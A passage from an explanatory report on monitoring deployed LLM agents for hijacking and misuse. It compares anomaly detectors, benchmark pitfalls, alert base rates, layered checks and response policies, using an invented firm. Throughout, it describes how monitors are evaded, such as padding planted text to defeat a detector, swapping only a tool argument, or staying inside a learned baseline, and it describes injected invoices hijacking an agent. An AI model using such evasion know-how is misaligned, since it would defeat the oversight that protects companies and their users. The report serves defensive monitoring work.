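Researchers more often split sessions randomly between training and testing. When Zavrak did this, the AUROC of a metadata detector rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with the same detector and data. The AUROC of a content detector of the same type rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

This happens because the detector can learn to recognise tasks. If 95 of every 100 sessions of an alarm-setting task are attacks (an invented figure), a detector that flags every session using the alarm tool will be right 95% of the time on that task without having learned anything about attacks. The fingerprint of the arguments can make tasks even easier to recognise, because two sessions of the same task may send a tool identical text. Recognising tasks doesn't help when the test contains only new ones.

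An own-history baseline is supposed to memorise an agent's usual tasks, though. The invoicing agent will process invoices all year, so it is fair to test its monitor on more invoices. A random split is misleading because the detector also memorises which tasks the attackers chose, and a company can't know those tasks in advance.

Not every dataset has this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports similar tests on *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions from five fields, including banking and medicine. A detector that only counted the calls to each tool had an AUROC of 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on new tasks. Tasks in the same field share the same 20 or so tools, so a tool's name reveals less about the task.

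But AgentDrift can't be used to test whether new access reveals that an agent has been hijacked. The software that checked the sessions rejected any step that used a tool outside the fixed list for its field, so a hijacked banking agent in this data never opens a medical record, for example.

### When only the argument changes

The altered bank account is most like an attack that changes only the input, meaning what the agent sends to a tool. Zavrak reports recall for each type of attack in one of the three splits. The graph neural network caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only the input (37%), compared with 82% of the 77 that changed only the output and 87% of the 527 that changed both. With only 57 input-only attacks, the true recall for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

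Zavrak's explanation is that swapping one value, such as a file path, barely changes the numbers that summarise the text. Account numbers also look much alike. Because the detector misses most such attacks, it can't replace Ana's phone call to the supplier.

A more detailed graph might have revealed some of these attacks. If each file were a separate resource, accessing a new file path would add an edge. Zavrak's metadata includes the tool's name but not the file's, so the experiment doesn't test this.

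Checking where a value came from may work better than checking what it looks like. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that records the source of every argument. When its first check is inconclusive, the monitor allows an action if the values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources, and it sends the remaining cases to a language model to decide. At Tarnfield, an account number from the supplier table could pass, while one that appeared only in the text of an invoice would need further checking.

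### Detectors that learn what is normal

TraceAegis, the system by Liu and colleagues, learns the usual order of tool calls from harmless runs only, so it comes closer to a baseline built from an agent's own history. The researchers tested it on two agents with fixed workflows, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests.

Each agent had 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs took an unfamiliar path, for example when someone asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files. The other half took a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

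TraceAegis uses a language model to write and check its rules, and the researchers tried five models. The best result for the clinic agent was 96% recall with 97% precision, and for the purchasing agent it was 93% recall with 94% precision. These figures are consistent with tests that had equal numbers of harmless and abnormal runs, in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of the clinic agent's harmless runs and 6% of the purchasing agent's.

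For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar path, whichever language model it used, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 runs with a familiar path. A plain check of the tool order would probably have found most of the unfamiliar paths. The paper compares TraceAegis only with language models working alone and with reduced versions of itself, so its results don't show how much better TraceAegis is than a rule that flags every unseen tool or order.

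The paper also doesn't state how the researchers divided the harmless runs between learning and testing, so it is unclear whether any of the test tasks were new. The workflows were so rigid that a harmless test run probably looked much like many of the runs used for learning.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. They planted 140 changes in its sequence of steps, such as writing the report before checking the findings, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them. The result is useful because the agent was in real use, but the paper gives no false positive rate for this test.

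AegisMCP, by Zhan and colleagues, is trained first on harmless activity, where it predicts edges hidden from it, and then on a small set of labelled attacks. The researchers tested it in a smart home with 19 simulated devices and one real camera, where about one session in ten was an attack. The attacks either sent private data out of the home through a chain of ordinary tools or installed a malicious tool server.

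| Detector | AUROC | Recall with false positives capped at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 56% |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 13% |
| Order of tool calls | 0.944 | 23% |

AegisMCP and the traffic detector had almost the same AUROC, but AegisMCP caught more than four times as many attacks at the threshold a household might use. Without training on harmless activity, AegisMCP's average precision (another measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless sessions) fell by more than 20 percentage points.

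Zavrak tried similar practice and found no such benefit. Once at least 5% of the training sessions had labels, a detector trained from scratch did about as well or better. The type of attack may explain the difference. AegisMCP's attackers often contacted new servers and destinations, which stand out against normal activity, while most RAS-Eval attacks changed only text.

The AegisMCP result has a serious weakness in its labels. The researchers labelled sessions using rules based on signs such as a call to a newly installed server or an unusual outgoing connection after access to sensitive data. Some of these signs are also inputs to the detector, so a high score partly measures how well the detector reproduces the rules. The researchers also split the data by session instead of by task, so tasks from the training data could reappear in the test data.

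*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines normal behaviour from the system's design. A language model reads the description of each agent and tool and lists the paths that work should follow, and security experts correct the list. This is closer to a declared scope than to a learned baseline. He, Wu and colleagues considered treating every path not on the list as a possible attack, but expected too many false alarms, so their system also keeps a list of likely attack paths.

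One paper tested a monitoring system on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. The system detected the staged attacks, but the paper gives no recall or false positive rate. In the email assistant, an attack could follow the same path as a harmless automatic reply, so the system also had to check the text of the messages and details such as the recipient's address to tell them apart.

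### Detectors trained on mistakes and attacks

Other detectors for agents' tool calls don't have a baseline of normal access. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find mistakes in agents' runs, such as repeating steps needlessly or carrying on after the task is finished. They made each faulty run by inserting an error into a correct one and having a language model write the rest. The dataset contained 63,484 runs, including the original correct ones.

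TrajAD's F1 score, averaged over correct and faulty runs, was 81.8% on new runs of familiar tasks. The researchers also tested it on tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world. A version trained without any of these tasks scored 83.1% on them, compared with 83.8% for a version trained with them. The version trained without them scored only 38% at locating the error.

The same procedure created the errors in every field, so TrajAD may have learned either something general about mistakes or only how to recognise that procedure.

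*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) tests a detector that reads OpenTelemetry traces. The detector is a language model with extra training on security data, though Zavrak mistakenly describes it as a tree-based classifier. Zavrak cites its false positive rate of 66.7%, but the test included only 15 harmless traces. The model called ten of them malicious and five suspicious. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

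The result is still bad, because the model classified none of the harmless traces as harmless and detected only nine of the 15 malicious ones. One of its false alarms was for an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which Tarnfield's reporting agent might do every morning.

Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data dealt with attacks, so the model probably learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. Telling it that most company workflows are harmless, and showing it examples, changed none of the measured results. This is a good reason to train on plenty of ordinary work, but the experiment provides little evidence about baselines, because the model never learned what was normal for any particular agent.

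### Why good results may not carry over

Abbasi and colleagues examined evaluations of eleven detectors, including TraceAegis, TrajAD and SentinelAgent. In the tests that mixed harmless and bad sessions, the share of bad sessions ranged from 16% to 86%. None of the evaluations varied this share, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

A detector's precision depends on the share of sessions that are attacks. On RAS-Eval, where that share is 86%, the recall and false positive rate of Zavrak's XGBoost detector give a precision of about 99%. With the same rates, its precision would be about 1.3% if only ten of 10,010 sessions were bad, as in Tarnfield's invented year.

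Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on tool counts and other metadata from AgentDrift. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the harmless ones designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often do odd but legitimate work can expect a rate closer to 39%.

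An AUROC of 0.879 is far better than the 0.64 that Zavrak got from metadata. But much of the signal came from the length of the tools' responses. Responses tended to be shorter in attacked sessions, probably because of how the benchmark's creators generated them. An attacker who writes part of a response can make it longer. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

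New tools caused a different failure. The researchers simulated them by hiding tool names during testing. When every name was hidden, the same detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the rate for a neural network that reads the order of calls rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names during training as well largely fixed the neural network, whose false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%. Without this fix, an update that gives an agent several new tools could make a detector like these nearly useless.

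Detectors did worst when tested on a benchmark they weren't trained on. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of agents doing tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking. All five had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of them, which reads the full text, had reached 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo.

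The detector's near-perfect scores came from quirks in the benchmark data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless sessions used for training but in fewer than 5% of the attacked sessions. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in almost every attacked run and in no harmless one. The detector had learned how each benchmark's creators wrote their data, so it would not help against an attacker who writes differently.

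One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did carry over between the benchmarks, and it needs no training on either. At each step, it gives a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, and the model judges whether the newest call serves a purpose other than the request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.934 on AgentDojo, where it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless ones. On AgentDrift it flagged 87% of hijacked runs and 31% of harmless ones, so its false positive rate still depended heavily on the data. The AgentDojo result may be too favourable, because Meta had also evaluated the monitor's instructions on that benchmark.

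This gives Tarnfield some support for comparing an agent's actions with its declared task, and a reason not to trust a detector trained on someone else's attacks until it has run on Tarnfield's own logs.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2026 appears to test baselines built from an agent's own history on deployed AI agents over several weeks. The November 2026 survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* divides the work on unusual agent behaviour into two groups. One uses explicit signals, such as the structure of a run, and the other has a language model judge the run in context. Neither approach requires a record of what a particular agent usually does.

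The nearest match is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which describes a monitor with a separate baseline for every person, device, service, job and container. The monitor checks for pairs never seen during learning, such as a service's first call to another service or a new reader's first access to a dataset, and scores unusual volumes in standard deviations. Tarnfield needs almost exactly this monitor, but an ordinary service or scheduled job doesn't choose its next step, so results for them may not hold for an AI agent.

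Some evidence suggests that looking for unusual behaviour is worthwhile even without labelled attacks. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that picks out agents' actions for a person to review. In three tests, reviewers using the tool found a confirmed problem within the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than when choosing actions at random. The tool also exposed a flaw in the coding benchmark Commit0, which had left old project history available to the agents. After a fix, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. However, these were benchmark runs, with no long record of any one agent's work.

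A proper experiment would need about six months of logs from several deployed agents, some with narrow jobs, like the invoicing agent, and some with exploratory ones, like the research agent. Six months should be long enough to include real updates to models, instructions and tools, since Zara, the interviewing agent, had three updates in under four months.

The researchers should build each baseline from the first four weeks and score the remaining weeks in order, using only what the company would have known on each day. A random split would put sessions from after an update into the training data, which would hide the problem the experiment is meant to measure. They should also report the two weeks after each update separately.

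A different team should insert the misuse, as in the PRODIGAL project, and the people running the detectors shouldn't know where it is. Ideally, that team would carry out the attacks on a working copy of the company's systems, because misuse pasted into a log could leave traces like the ones in AgentDrift, and a detector might learn those traces instead of the misuse itself. Some of the attackers should know how the baseline works and try to stay within it.

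Results should be reported separately for each kind of misuse, because an average mostly reflects the most common kind. In RAS-Eval, the attacks that changed only a tool's input were so few that their low recall barely affected overall recall. With 200 cases of one kind of misuse, the uncertainty in its recall would be at most about seven percentage points either way. Measuring the false positive rate takes more data. If a detector raised no false alarms in 3,000 independent harmless sessions, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

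Every detector should have to beat the simplest rule, which is to flag every new edge. On employees' logins, Garchery and Granitzer found that a rule of this sort did about as well as a neural network. For Tarnfield's kinds of misuse, the comparison would look like this:

| Inserted misuse | Does the new-edge rule catch it? | What a better detector would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential used to copy familiar tables | No | Notice the change in volume or the unfamiliar source of the calls |
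| Overreach into a system the agent has never used | Yes | Raise fewer alarms about harmless first uses |
| Injection into a new tool | Yes | Raise fewer alarms about harmless first uses |
| Injection within usual tools | No | Read the arguments or trace where they came from |
| Hand-off to an agent that already has access | No | Record which agent made the request |

A comparison between the new-edge rule and a learned score is fair only if both flag the same number of sessions. Over six months, the rule would flag about 18 new edges for the invoicing agent and more than 2,000 for the research agent. A learned score can't save much review work on the invoicing agent, so it would be worth having there only if it caught misuse that adds no edge. On the research agent, it could be worth having if it found the same misuse as the rule with far fewer false alarms.

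## Turning scores into alerts and action

A company much larger than Tarnfield might run 100,000 agent sessions a day, ten of them bad. These counts, like all the figures for Tarnfield, are invented. Zavrak's graph neural network had a recall of 0.769 and a false positive rate of 0.107 on RAS-Eval. At those rates, the company would get about 8 real alerts a day and 10,700 false ones. With XGBoost's rates of 0.927 and 0.071, it would get about 9 real alerts and 7,100 false ones. Nobody can read that many, so the company needs a way to find the few real ones.

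### Why most alerts are false

If a share $b$ of sessions is bad, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)f}$$

Here $b$ is 0.0001. About one alert in 1,400 is real with the graph neural network, and about one in 770 with XGBoost. For half the alerts to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal. At a recall of 0.769, that requires

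$$f = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.769}{0.9999} \approx 0.00008$$

The company would then get 8 false alerts a day instead of 10,700. Better recall hardly relaxes the required false positive rate, which is still about 0.00009 at XGBoost's recall of 0.927.

The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with an imaginary network that has 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if it catches every intrusion.

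Even if 50% of alerts are correct, that may be too few. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false.

Tarnfield has a smaller version of the problem. Its invoicing agent runs 10,010 sessions a year, so a false positive rate of 0.107 would produce about three false alerts a day. Ana could read that many, but she would go through about 140 alerts, or nearly seven weeks' worth, for every real one. By the time a real one arrived, she might well be dismissing alerts unread.

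### How far a stricter threshold helps

Raising the threshold removes false alerts but also some real ones. Zavrak reports error rates at only one threshold, so estimating the rest of the trade-off requires an assumption. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad sessions follow two bell curves of the same width. The published rates then imply AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.98, close to the measured 0.917 and 0.975, so the assumption seems reasonable as a rough guide. For 100,000 sessions a day, it gives:

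| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day, graph neural network | Real alerts a day, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

At 100 false alerts a day, which a small team might manage, XGBoost still catches four of the ten bad sessions. Raising its threshold until half its alerts were real would leave it catching fewer than one bad session a day. Set the same way, the graph neural network would give the company about one real alert and one false alert a year.

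These estimates depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores may behave differently. RAS-Eval is too small to check the estimates. A fifth of its 605 harmless sessions is about 120, and one false alarm among them is a rate of 0.8%, about a hundred times the rate the company needs.

### Making alerts worth reading

Using one alert threshold for every resource wastes effort. Suppose Ana needs ten minutes to check an alert, and catching a bad payroll read early saves Tarnfield 400 hours of work. Checking payroll alerts is worthwhile if more than one in 2,400 is real. If catching a bad read of the price list saves only an hour, checking those alerts is worthwhile only if more than one in six is real. Tarnfield can therefore use a low threshold for payroll and a high one for the price list.

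Combining signals can help much more if their errors have different causes. Suppose all ten of the larger company's bad sessions involve stolen credentials. Eight come from an unfamiliar network address, as do 100 harmless sessions. The graph neural network would flag about six of those eight and 11 of the 100. If the company alerted only on sessions that met both conditions, more than a third of its alerts would be real, but it would miss four bad sessions instead of two.

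Combining signals helps less when they share a cause. An update might move some agents to a new server and also change how they work. If the detector then flagged 50 of the 100 harmless sessions, only one alert in nine would be real. Checking for unfamiliar addresses also won't catch an agent that follows planted instructions, because the agent still runs on its usual machine.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends adding signals from outside the agent's baseline, such as calls from unexpected regions or contact with known malicious addresses. Fixed rules can also provide such signals. For example, one rule in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* detects commands that search for private keys and passwords. Such a rule doesn't depend on the agent's past behaviour, so an ordinary change in workload is unlikely to trigger both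 the rule and a baseline alert.

Grouping alerts by agent also shortens the list. Suppose the larger company has 500 agents, each with 200 sessions a day. An average agent would have about 21 false alerts. If one agent had all ten bad sessions, it would have about 28 alerts, but so would around 40 others by chance. Forty agents are far easier to review than 10,700 sessions, though still a lot for one day. Grouping works better when a thief leaves many traces under one identity, which Axelsson accepted could happen.

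The team can also follow a quick check with a slower, more careful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one such system. In auto mode, Claude Code, a coding tool, acts without asking its user to approve each step. It allows some routine actions automatically, and a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest. If the model decides to block an action, it reconsiders with detailed reasoning.

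| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

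These rates are for single actions, so they are only a rough guide to whole sessions. If they applied to the larger company's sessions, it would get 8 real alerts and 400 false ones a day. That is far fewer false alerts than 10,700, but still only one alert in 50 would be real. If the company started with the graph neural network, a second check would have to keep every real alert and remove more than 99.9% of the false ones for half of the remaining alerts to be real.

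### Google's and Microsoft's products

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a commercial example of layered checking. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the version in private preview in September. A lightweight filter scans all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model examines the sessions the filter flags. Google Cloud lists a third layer, which analyses individual tool calls and their parameters.

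Pogorelec's example is an agent that can list a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Tarnfield's bulk day is similar. A filter could flag the 868 calls to the invoice table, and a language model could then check whether Ana had asked for an audit.

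If the filter mainly counts calls, a session with an altered bank account might never reach the language model.

Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions, which should narrow the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns a baseline of each agent's activity and flags agents whose behaviour looks risky. Microsoft documents six signals:

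- **Unfamiliar resource access:** the agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually use.
- **Sign-in spike:** it signs in more often than usual.
- **Failed access attempt:** it tries to open a resource without permission.
- **Sign-in by risky user:** it acts for a person whose own account may be compromised.
- **Confirmed compromised:** an administrator has marked the agent as compromised.
- **Threat intelligence:** its activity matches known attack patterns.

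At Tarnfield, the agent's payroll read could trigger the signal for unfamiliar access if Entra treats payroll as a separate resource. The day with 868 searches might not trigger any signal, because an agent can make that many searches after signing in once.

An administrator who investigates a false alarm can choose "confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" closes the case but still allows the system to flag the same behaviour again. An administrator who isn't sure why an agent made an unusual call should choose "dismiss risk", because "confirm safe" may cause the system to miss a theft.

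Neither company's documentation gives a recall or false positive rate for its product. Microsoft recommends combining the risk signals with a policy that blocks risky agents. It says the effect on users is low because "legitimate agents are unaffected", which would be true only if the system never flagged a legitimate agent by mistake.

A customer could measure false alarms by running either product for a month without automatic blocking, but would need to plant misuse to measure recall. Google is working on letting customers write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic.

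### Choosing a response

If one alert in 50 is real, a company that revokes a credential after every alert will interrupt harmless work 49 times for each real case. A more sensible policy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence and the damage a mistake would do.

| Response | How fast it can be | Cost of a false alarm at Tarnfield | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Immediate | Almost none | The agent carries on |
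| Ask a person | Minutes or hours | Ana's time and a late invoice | She may approve out of habit |
| Narrow permissions | Seconds, if automatic | Some invoices wait | The agent can misuse what it still has |
| Revoke the credential | Seconds or minutes, if automatic | All invoices wait | Any other credentials still work |
| Stop the agent | Seconds or minutes, if automatic | All invoices wait, and half-finished work may be lost | A thief can keep using the credential |

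People are not very reliable at deciding whether to approve an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

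The fall within a session is good evidence against sending Ana every alert, even though testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. She may pay more attention to a few larger questions, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

A monitor can also refuse one tool call and let the agent continue. In auto mode, Claude receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Letting the agent continue makes false alarms much less disruptive. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, about one in 20 of Tarnfield's invoices, at 12 calls each, would have at least one wrongful refusal. If every refusal ended the session, Ana would regularly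 be left with unfinished invoices, whereas a retry might take a few seconds.

For serious cases, AWS recommends an automatic sequence:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending work, so that investigators can see what happened.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a rule that denies everything to its account.
3. Notify the systems that depend on it, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

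AWS warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because somebody could restart the agent with the same permissions. In the Drift thefts, stopping the chat agent alone would probably have achieved even less, because the intruder had the tokens and didn't need the agent to be running.

AWS also suggests requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return to service, and testing the whole procedure every quarter. Without these tests, Tarnfield might not discover until a real theft that none of its staff know how to pay the suppliers without the agent.

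Attackers can exploit automatic responses. Anyone who can email Tarnfield an invoice could plant text that makes the agent try to open payroll. If one failed attempt revokes the agent's credential, the sender can stop Tarnfield's invoice processing whenever they like. Refusing the call and alerting Ana would be a better first response.

### Acting before the harm is done

Many monitors examine activity only after it has happened. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, and all six of Microsoft's signals are "offline". Neither can prevent the action that triggers an alert, though either may limit what happens next.

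Responders may have very little time. The main Drift export took just over three minutes, while AWS notes that an agent can keep operating for hours before someone quarantines it by hand. Mandiant (2026) reports that attackers have begun to let AI agents run whole stages of an attack, so both the misused agent and the intruder may act faster than an analyst can read an alert.

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows that the number of alerts can be manageable even when checks happen after an agent acts. IT Brief Australia reports about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of sessions, or at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. Many came from OpenAI's own tests. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so its recall is unknown. Faster checks might eventually let the monitor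 intervene before an agent acts.

A company can sometimes make time to review an agent's actions by delaying their consequences. If Tarnfield's agent enters invoices during the day but the bank sends the money the next morning, an evening review can still stop a bad payment. This kind of delay doesn't help once somebody has copied the supplier table, so sensitive data needs a check before the agent reads it, or a limit on how much it can read at once.

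### What a permission list leaves for a baseline

A fixed permission list can enforce the invoicing agent's declared scope, so an attempt to read payroll fails instead of only triggering an alert.

The remaining misuse looks like this:

| Event | Permission list | Access baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to read payroll | Blocks it | Can flag the attempt |
| Agent makes 868 calls to the invoice table | Allows it, unless the list has a volume limit | Can flag the volume |
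| Thief uses the agent's login for a few ordinary searches | Allows it | Finds little, unless it records where calls come from |
| Agent enters the wrong bank account | Allows it | Finds nothing unusual |
| Research agent sends data to a new website | Allows it if the web is open | May flag the amount sent, but new sites are normal |

Adding a list can make a baseline look worse while making a company safer. Suppose a list prevents six of the larger company's ten bad sessions. The graph neural network would then produce about 3 real alerts a day instead of 8, with the same 10,700 false ones. The share of real alerts falls because the list has already prevented the easier cases.

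Allowlists are often too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any shell command. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. People had presumably added these rules to avoid interruptions. An administrator might similarly give an agent access to a whole database because listing individual tables takes too long.

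In November, Google released a preview of a check that can block tool calls an allowlist would permit (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). A language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language, and blocks any call that fails either test. In Google's example, a finance agent may send email, but it may not send unreleased results to an outside investor. The agent also has permission to delete drafts, but the check stops it from deleting them when the instruction comes from hidden text in a document.

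Tarnfield could write a rule that limits the agent to bank accounts in the supplier table, but Google warns that the model's verdicts can vary and recommends first testing the rule without blocking.

A baseline can also help tighten the access list. If an agent or employee has no logged use of a resource for months, someone can ask whether they still need it. However, a table needed only for a quarterly report can look unused for nearly three months.
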